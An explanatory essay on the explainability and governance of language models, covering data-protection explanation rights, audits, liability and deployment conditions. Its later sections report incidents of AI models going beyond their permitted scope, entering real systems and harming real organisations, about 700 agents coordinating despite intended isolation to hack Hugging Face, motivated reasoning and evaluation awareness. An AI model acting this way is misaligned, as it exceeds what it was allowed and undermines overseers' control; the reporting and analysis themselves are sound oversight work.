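Suppose a bank in Vienna rents a language model from a developer and builds a lending tool on it. An applicant submits a form, a year of bank statements and a letter explaining a nine-month gap in her employment. The model returns a score of 41 out of 100 and a paragraph about her "unstable income". The bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 50.

The applicant can demand the personal data the bank used, including the score, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. She can also demand an explanation. The bank could simply forward the model's paragraph, but that may not be faithful. It would do better to run the model again on altered versions of her file, perhaps 20 times each, and average the scores:

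| Version of the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 41 |
| No overdraft in March | 44 |
| Debts half as large | 47 |
| No gap in employment | 53 |

The bank can now tell her truthfully that she would probably have got the loan without the gap. The Court suggested that this kind of statement could be enough. She can point out that she spent the nine months caring for her father and has since returned to the same job, and ask a loan officer to take that into account.

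However, the averages may hide variation between runs. If single runs on the original file range from 35 to 51, she would sometimes have been approved with the same papers. She was then rejected partly because of bad luck, and to be honest the bank would have to tell her so in its letter. The bank could avoid this by always deciding on the average of many runs.

The bank can also find only the influences it thinks to test. If her file contained 30 facts, changing each in turn, with 20 runs per change, would take 600 runs and cost $6 at one cent a run. Testing all 435 pairs of facts would take 8,700 runs and cost $87, and testing all 4,060 groups of three would take 81,200 runs and cost $812. The bank could therefore afford to test single facts for every refused applicant, and even pairs for a large loan.

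But her letter also has a tone, a level of formality and perhaps a mention of her church, any of which might affect the score. The bank could test whether mentioning religion affects the score, and the Omnibus extended to deployers a legal basis for processing sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The bank still couldn't test every way of phrasing the letter.

The "principles" that the Court refers to are harder to disclose. The altered files show what would have changed this result, but the applicant may want to know how the model treats gaps in employment generally. There may be no general answer, because a model can judge the same fact differently from one file to the next, as Arcuschin and colleagues found. If the bank told her that it regards gaps of over six months as a risk, the model might not follow that rule for the next applicant. She is also entitled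 to know which of her data the bank used. The model processed every word in her file, but nobody knows exactly which details affected the result.

The bank can obtain the documents that Article 53 reserves for companies building on a model. From these it might learn that the developer trained the model mainly on English text, which matters for letters in German, but not why this file scored 41. If it had bought a finished lending tool instead, it would eventually get the instructions that Article 13 requires, including accuracy for different groups where relevant. In either case, the bank can probably learn about individual decisions only by running the model.

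Austria's data protection authority can require the bank to hand over whatever it needs for its investigation, such as the instructions the bank gave the model, the cut-off of 50 and the log of the decision. It can also ask for the altered runs and choose some of its own. But the power to demand the weights from the developer belongs to the Commission, which doesn't decide complaints about loans, so the authority handling her case lacks the deepest form of regulatory access. This matters less than it might, because even with the weights, present methods could hardly explain why the gap in her employment lowered her score by 12 points.

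If the bank were in Chicago, it would have to name the main reasons for refusing her. "Gap in employment" would probably be accurate, since the bank tested it, but "unstable income" would be accurate only if changing her income also changed the score. If no single change had raised her score above 50, and the combinations that raised it made no obvious sense together, the bank could not honestly send her a short list of reasons. It would have to let a loan officer decide on grounds the officer could state, or go back to something like the scorecard.

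### Secrets, security, gaming and overload

Companies object that explanations give away trade secrets. Austria generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Similarly, the Commission's rules on evaluating models require its outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

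The most useful explanations also reveal few secrets. A competitor would learn almost nothing about the developer's weights or the bank's instructions from "You would have been approved without the gap." The expert's list posed a greater risk to Dun & Bradstreet, because a rival might be able to copy its product using a formula and a year of scores.

Security is a better reason to withhold information from the public. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The weights of a dangerous model are even more sensitive. Giving a regulator a copy creates another opportunity for theft, so it may be safer for the regulator's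 experts to work on the developer's own machines.

Some people will also use an explanation to game the system, and how worrying this is depends on what they do. A loan applicant who learns that debts count against her and pays some off becomes a better risk. But if she learns that formal prose raises her score, she can have a chatbot rewrite her letter and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. In that case, the bank's real problem is that its model rewards formal prose. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks, because a list of the warning signs mainly helps fraudsters. An authority can examine those criteria without publishing them.

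Developers can also game a test by training a model on cases that resemble it. To address part of this problem, the Commission's rules let it require a developer to switch off any logging that would record how the Commission uses the model. The developer then can't learn the test questions from its logs and train the next version to answer them.

The last worry is that people will receive more than they can use. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The Court of Justice rejected disclosure of the formula alone for much the same reason, since CK could hardly have used it to contest the decision. An auditor, however, might well want the formula, the values and the full list of scores.

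All four objections count against publishing everything to everyone, but they count much less against giving each recipient what that recipient needs. The public can have a summary, the applicant a few tested reasons, the bank the model's known limits, and the authority the logs and, where it matters, the weights. The weakness is that the applicant has to trust an authority to check what she can't see. CK had information that contradicted the real decision, and it took an expert and several courts just to establish what the agency had to tell her. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little, but the Court of Justice didn't rule until February 2025, and it then sent the case back to the court in Vienna.

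## Accountability: who must answer, to whom, and on what evidence

CK could make Dun & Bradstreet explain her credit rating because an authority and several courts had power over the company. Someone who reads a developer's published safety report has no such way to make the developer explain itself, even if the report contains far more information than CK ever received.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from another body, as when an ombudsman's findings lead a parliament to act. But they have to be possible, because otherwise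 the actor is only providing information.

A developer might release a model with a 200-page report on its tests. If no law requires the report, the developer can leave out whatever it likes and need not reply when a reader asks about a missing test. Once an official can demand the missing results and fine the company for withholding them, the report becomes part of a process that holds the developer accountable.

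### Disclosure that nobody can act on

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten reasons why seeing into a system may not give people any control over it. Several concern the audience more than the system. Disclosure leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare the information, and few have time to do so. Exposure works only on companies that shame can hurt, and firms that trade in personal data have survived a lot of exposure. A company can also comply with disclosure rules by releasing so much material that nobody finds the important information.

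Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For language models that audience is small, since few people outside the developers have both the skill and the time to question a safety report.

Ananny and Crawford also argue for looking across a system, at the people, companies and data that the software connects, instead of inside it. The hiring experiments partly support them. One model's racial gap became large only when the researchers added an employer's description of itself, so someone who studied the model without that text would have missed it. But the researchers then removed most of the gap by editing the model's activations, a remedy that an auditor who looked only across the system would not have found.

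### What auditors examine, and with what access

An audit makes disclosure more like giving an account, because someone with relevant skills asks the questions. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three levels and argue that these give real assurance only if coordinated.

- **Governance audits** examine the developer's procedures, such as who can stop a release and what happens to a bad test result.
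- **Model audits** examine what the model can do and where it fails, before anyone builds a product on it. The auditors often need to review the training data too.
- **Application audits** examine a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it.

A screening model could pass the first two and fail the third if its bias appears only in an employer's setup. If nobody reports the failure to the developer, the next employer will have the same problem.

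*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor might have. These include black-box access, white-box access, and "outside-the-box" access to documents about how the developer built and tested the model.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and comparing outputs | Failures that no test happens to trigger, and their causes |
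| White-box | Searching systematically for harmful inputs, retraining the model, examining and editing activations | Which of the developer's decisions produced a fault |
| Documents | Tracing a fault to the training data or a design choice, and seeing which tests the developer skipped | Whether the documents match the model |

White-box access improves even ordinary testing. Auditors who have the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to revise the prompt step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. This can reveal dangerous prompts that they would never have guessed. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to see whether an ability that the developer trained it to hide comes back easily.

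Documents are better for assigning responsibility. If a model penalises African American English because a filter removed most of the dialect from its training text, only the company's files will show who approved that filter.

Until now, developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to admit auditors. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law will create the obligation that Bovens's definition includes and voluntary audits lack. How much the auditors learn will still depend on their access.

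### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR had unusually close access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had evaluators at the company for more than eleven weeks, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

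METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Testing a model could not have answered this, so the assessment was closer to what Mökander calls a governance audit. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

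The public can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement that let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to announce that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

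That is much better than silent redaction, because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. A second expert might have interpreted it differently, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

The access did correct the public record on one point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

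METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, so the timing doesn't prove that METR's review was the reason.

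METR could question and judge Anthropic, and had done so before. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR can't fine a developer or stop a release, and it works on terms that the developer has accepted. In another review, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions, but readers would not have known about a review that it had vetoed.

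Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the redacted evidence from competitors, but that reason does not apply to a public authority. A law could let the developer redact the published version but require it to give the authority the full version, along with METR's reasoning. The authority could then ask another expert to check the inference.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on what employees are free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper that recommended reading models' written reasoning while it remains informative.

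According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

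An outsider would need to see the communications to judge between these accounts. Both sides have a point about audits. A company will hesitate to let evaluators in if its staff can tell them anything, and evaluators will learn little if staff think they could lose their jobs for answering candidly. The usual solution is to agree in advance what an auditor may ask and to protect anyone who answers. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but does not cover conversations with a private evaluator.

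### Investigating models that entered real systems

In 2026, several developers found that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. The companies then had to explain what their models had done and why, which is harder than reporting test scores.

Four of the cases involved Claude models in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Having to prepare an account for METR improved this search, because while gathering the material Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and these contained the fourth case.

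The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious. This result would be more reassuring if a system from another developer had repeated the review on a sample, since a Claude model may share the blind spots of the models it is judging.

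In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies a failure of operational security in these cases, taken together, and two faults in the models: willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, which here means discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases from its own tests.

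A transcript can't fully support a charge of "motivated reasoning", because the charge is about what happened inside the model. Suppose a model writes that a company's website is "probably part of the exercise" and carries on. If its activations represented the website as fake, it made a mistake, but if they represented the website as real, the charge is much stronger. Investigating such incidents is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Investigators can read the activations from a recorded run, then alter a representation and see whether the model's decision changes when the run resumes from the same point.

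The same tools could help with a disagreement about the remedy. Newer models behaved better on the institute's test, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The test transcripts look much the same either way. Suppressing that awareness, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would provide some evidence, but the results would be hard to interpret for the same reasons as in that case.

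After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outsiders investigated at OpenAI's offices. Two were METR employees and one was a contractor from Redwood Research, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that, in six days on site, they established that roughly 700 agents had coordinated to pursue goals none could have achieved alone, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss this cause of the hack, however closely it inspected the agent's weights.

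Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to this for METR. Closer access makes evaluators targets for attackers too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

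Investigators can also give evidence to a forum that has more power than they do. METR's president told a United States Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congress can pass laws and compel witnesses, but it could hardly have reconstructed the behaviour of 700 agents by itself.

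### Companies that point to someone else

People who have been harmed usually want compensation, which an audit doesn't provide. To get it, they have to go to court, where the first dispute is often about who acted.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount for bereaved relatives within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because its actual policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

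Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot had made the promise, because Moffatt had a screenshot of it and the airline was responsible for its website.

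*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, is a harder case. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that the employers make the decisions. In July 2024, the judge let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the decision to its tools. Under that theory, discrimination law applies to a company that screens applicants for an employer, even if it uses software to do so.

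In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, Mobley's lawyers will need data on who applied and who advanced, which Workday and its customers hold. The lawyers can show that older applicants do worse without explaining how the software works internally. But Workday may then argue that the tools were measuring legitimate qualifications, and testing that argument would require finding out what the tools responded to.

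### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses the difficulty of proof. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person can sue the maker of the finished product and, if a component made it defective, the maker of the component. For an app built on a language model, the component maker may be the model's developer.

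The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Two sets of rules help her with the evidence. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

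- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Another presumption is meant for products like language models. If the claimant still finds it excessively difficult to prove defect or causation after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, she only has to show that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the damage, or both, depending on which is too difficult to prove. The court then presumes what she has shown to be likely, and the company can try to prove the opposite. Under the directive's preamble, she needn't explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

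Because Europe has delayed its rules on high-risk AI, a claimant can't rely on the presumption about broken safety rules if the rule in question doesn't apply yet.

Developers keep some strong defences. One excuses a company if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may choose not to allow it. A developer may use a model's opacity to argue that no existing method could have revealed the fault. But the defence fails if the fault could have been discovered, even if nobody could have explained it, and a thousand ordinary test questions might have been enough to discover it.

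It is also unclear whether bad advice makes software defective. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the information and not in the paper. The new directive covers software but still excludes information, so courts will have to decide whether a sentence generated by a model counts as software or as information.

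### One wrong answer under three rules

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a medication app whether she can add ibuprofen for her back. The app, which runs on a language model, answers that a few days will be fine. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, and the leaflets of both drugs warn against it. She has a stomach bleed that costs her 60,000 euros in lost earnings and care. The model usually gives the right warning, and nobody can find out why it didn't this time.

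**She has to prove fault.** The company shows that it tested the app on thousands of questions about medicines, with good results. Her expert can't name a precaution that would have prevented this answer, because nobody knows what caused it. She probably loses. She would do better if the company's files showed that staff had seen wrong answers about this pair of drugs and released the app anyway, or had never tested combinations of drugs. That evidence would be in emails and test logs, which she could use without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

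**If the company is strictly liable for a defect,** it no longer matters how careful the company was. The patient's expert asks the app the question in 1,000 different wordings and gets the dangerous answer 40 times. Whatever mechanism produced those answers, a court might well decide that people are entitled to expect better than a 4 per cent failure rate on such a well-known danger. But if the company has replaced the model and kept no copy of the old version, the expert can't run the test, and the patient again lacks the evidence she needs.

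The injured user shows the court the conversation, the leaflets and her medical records, which make a defect likely. The court then presumes a defect, and the company has to prove that the app was safe enough or that something else caused the bleeding, such as an ulcer she already had. The company can't explain the app's answer any better than she can, so it will often have to pay.

The European directive combines the last two, with strict liability as the basic rule and the presumption for claimants who need it. Invented numbers show how much the burden of proof can matter before anyone reaches a courtroom. Assume that each side pays its own costs:

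| Rule | Her chance of winning | Cost of her evidence | Average result of suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 20% | €20,000 | 0.2 × 60,000 − 20,000 = −€8,000 |
| Strict liability | 50% | €20,000 | 0.5 × 60,000 − 20,000 = €10,000 |
| Presumed defect | 80% | €5,000 | 0.8 × 60,000 − 5,000 = €43,000 |

Under the fault rule, a sensible lawyer would tell her not to sue. She would bear all the consequences of the opacity, and no court statistics would record them. Under the presumption, the company would bear most of those consequences.

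This will sometimes be unfair to the company, which may pay for bleeding that its app didn't cause. It may also raise the price of a useful app or keep it off the market. The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 proposal that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. The patient can do almost nothing about the model's opacity, but the company can keep old versions and logs, test common drug combinations, or send such questions to a conventional drug-interaction database, which would be cheap and would work even if nobody ever understood the model.

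In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Claimants would still have had to prove carelessness, but courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the carelessness had caused the AI's output. It would then have mattered much less that the patient's expert could not trace the answer to a missing precaution. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

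The withdrawal matters most to people the Product Liability Directive leaves out. That directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under it. A woman wrongly rejected for a job by a screening model can't claim under it, and neither can the loan applicant in Vienna.

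An older rule may help the job applicant. In 1989, the Court of Justice heard a case about Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid its staff individual supplements. Women earned nearly 7 per cent less than men on average, and employees couldn't see how the company had worked out anyone's pay. The Court ruled that if a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. European law has since extended this shift in the burden of proof to other kinds of discrimination, including in hiring.

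A court could treat a language model that screens applicants in much the same way. The employer would then have to justify a gap it can't explain, or stop using the model. But the applicant first needs the average for people like her, which one rejection letter doesn't contain. The women at Danfoss had a trade union to collect the figures, but a rejected applicant would need an auditor's results or a court order for the employer's records.

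## Making deployment depend on what is understood

A developer or deployer has to meet a deployment condition before releasing a model or putting it to a given use, whereas courts and auditors mostly deal with models already in use. A rule against releasing models that nobody understands needs four parts: what triggers it, what evidence meets it, who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and what follows if it isn't. If a law told hospitals to "understand" their models but left out the last two parts, each hospital would judge its own understanding, and most would probably decide it was good enough.

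| Condition | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opaque model where a readable one will do | A high-stakes decision | A comparison of accuracy | A regulator or court | The readable model takes over |
| Limits graded by stakes | How bad a mistake could be | Safeguards set for that level of harm | Usually the deployer, subject to checks | Narrower use, or a person decides |
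| Inspection of internals | A very capable new model | Tests on weights and activations | An inspector | No release until the developer fixes the fault |
| Safety case | A training run or a release | A written argument with support for each step | Reviewers in the company, or a regulator | More safeguards, or delay |
| Staged release | Each widening of use | The record so far | Whoever supervises the use | Human checks stay, or return |

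Of the five, only the inspection of internals requires looking inside the model, and no legislature appears to have made such inspection a condition of release.

### The case against unnecessary black boxes

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known argument for keeping opaque models out of serious decisions. Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The second model can't match the original in every case, or the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even when they agree, they may use different information. The second model might predict arrests from a defendant's race when the original uses age and criminal record, which correlate with race.

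Rudin considers it a myth that opaque models are more accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and past convictions. People put up with opaque models because they expect this extra accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more from being able to read the results, which led them to correct mistakes in the data.

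COMPAS, the program that informs decisions about detaining defendants, uses more than 130 factors. On data from a county in Florida, Rudin reports, these rules were about as accurate:

1. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
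4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check these rules against his own record. Clerks also have many more chances to make a mistake with COMPAS. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would at least force them to try some. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, goes a little further than Rudin's rule and suggests that a marginally less accurate interpretable model may be acceptable where the consequences are substantial.

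It can be hard to tell whether an interpretable model "performs as well" as an opaque one. Suppose a bank tests a scorecard and a language model on 1,000 past loans. The scorecard predicts 840 outcomes correctly and the language model 850. They disagree about 60 loans, and the language model is right about 35 of these. If each were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time, so the bank can't show that the language model is better and would have to use the scorecard. If the same proportions held for 10,000 loans, the gap would almost never arise by chance. Somebody would then have to decide whether one more correct prediction per hundred loans is worth losing the scorecard's reasons for its predictions.

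Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data in tables, though, and organisations often want a language model because their information isn't in a table. A letter explaining a gap in employment can't be interpreted with a short list of rules. Rudin's rule would therefore keep a language model from scoring a form with ten boxes, but might well allow it to read the letter. A bank could have the model extract facts from the letter ("nine months out of work, caring for her father") and then use a published scorecard to make the decision. The extraction would still be opaque, but the applicant could compare the extracted facts with what she wrote.

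### Safeguards that depend on the stakes

Most existing rules on use allow deployers to keep opaque models but require more safeguards as the possible harm grows. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers for AI agents. Critical uses can do irreversible harm, high-risk uses can do serious harm that people can recover from, moderate uses have limited consequences, and low-risk uses produce results that are easy to verify. Each phase of development also has expected evidence and ends with a decision about whether to proceed, though nobody has tested this framework in practice. Placing all of healthcare in the critical tier is rather crude, since chemotherapy carries much greater risks than acne cream.

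The EU's AI Act also starts from a list of uses. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. For lending, these duties begin in December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. But a loan officer who takes a fluent, invented reason for a refusal as the real one is not interpreting the output correctly, even if she has the authority to overrule it. She will be able to oversee the system better if the bank also gives her the results of running it on altered versions of the loan file.

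American bank supervisors took a similar approach in 2011, in guidance that shaped how banks manage the risk of faulty models. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by competent people with enough independence and influence to get changes made. Banks were to check whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a vendor kept a model's details secret, a bank could rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. The supervisors therefore treated opacity as a reason for more testing, and they let the bank decide whether to use the model, subject to review by its examiners.

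Research on models' internals could help with that monitoring. In *Beyond the black box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2026) present interpretability as a way to identify and locate changes in the mechanisms of language models used in finance. Such changes matter because a bank's tests of last month's model may not apply to this month's. But the method needs white-box access, so a bank that rents its model through an API would have to ask the developer to apply it.

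Since 2016, American law has exempted software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that cites the guideline and test result it used is more likely to qualify than one that returns only a drug's name. The basis means the medical grounds, which a doctor can check without knowing how the program computed its answer. Software that doesn't qualify may need review by the Food and Drug Administration, which looks mainly for evidence that a device is safe and works. The agency can also approve a plan for later updates in advance, so the developer doesn't have to submit each one for review.

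### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that makes deployment depend on a model's record and, under its reported terms, requires no explanation of the model. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the company Nolla Health may use AI for one year to issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments, chosen from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

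An AI that made a serious mistake with 3 per cent of patients would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 without one (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the physicians can rule out rates above about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That seems good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes mean a rash or a wasted month. But one dangerous prescription in 170 would be intolerable for warfarin, so a state that copied the schedule for that drug would need far more patients before loosening the checks.

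The total can also hide how few patients in a small group were checked. Some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy. Suppose that 10 of the first 500 patients are pregnant and the AI treats all 10 correctly. Its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an AI with that error rate would treat all 10 correctly about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A better condition would count patients in each group at special risk and restart the count whenever the company changes the model. It would also set the number of mistakes that brings the earlier checks back.

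With those additions, staged release is probably the best of the five conditions for work like this, because doctors can recognise a bad prescription, mistakes come to light fairly soon, and the harm is usually small. Staged release suits hiring much less well, because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It would fail completely for a model that behaves well only while people are checking.

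### Safety cases and the arguments they use

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that structured safety documents be "required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The requirement would apply well before release, which makes sense because models have broken into real systems during internal tests. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it's hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

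In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the main arguments that such a case could use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, or that it wouldn't try even if it could. They add a further argument, for the more distant future, that relies on the judgement of other AI systems. Inability is the easiest to support, because a model that fails simple hacking tests probably can't attack a power station. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows how this argument stops working as models become more capable. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

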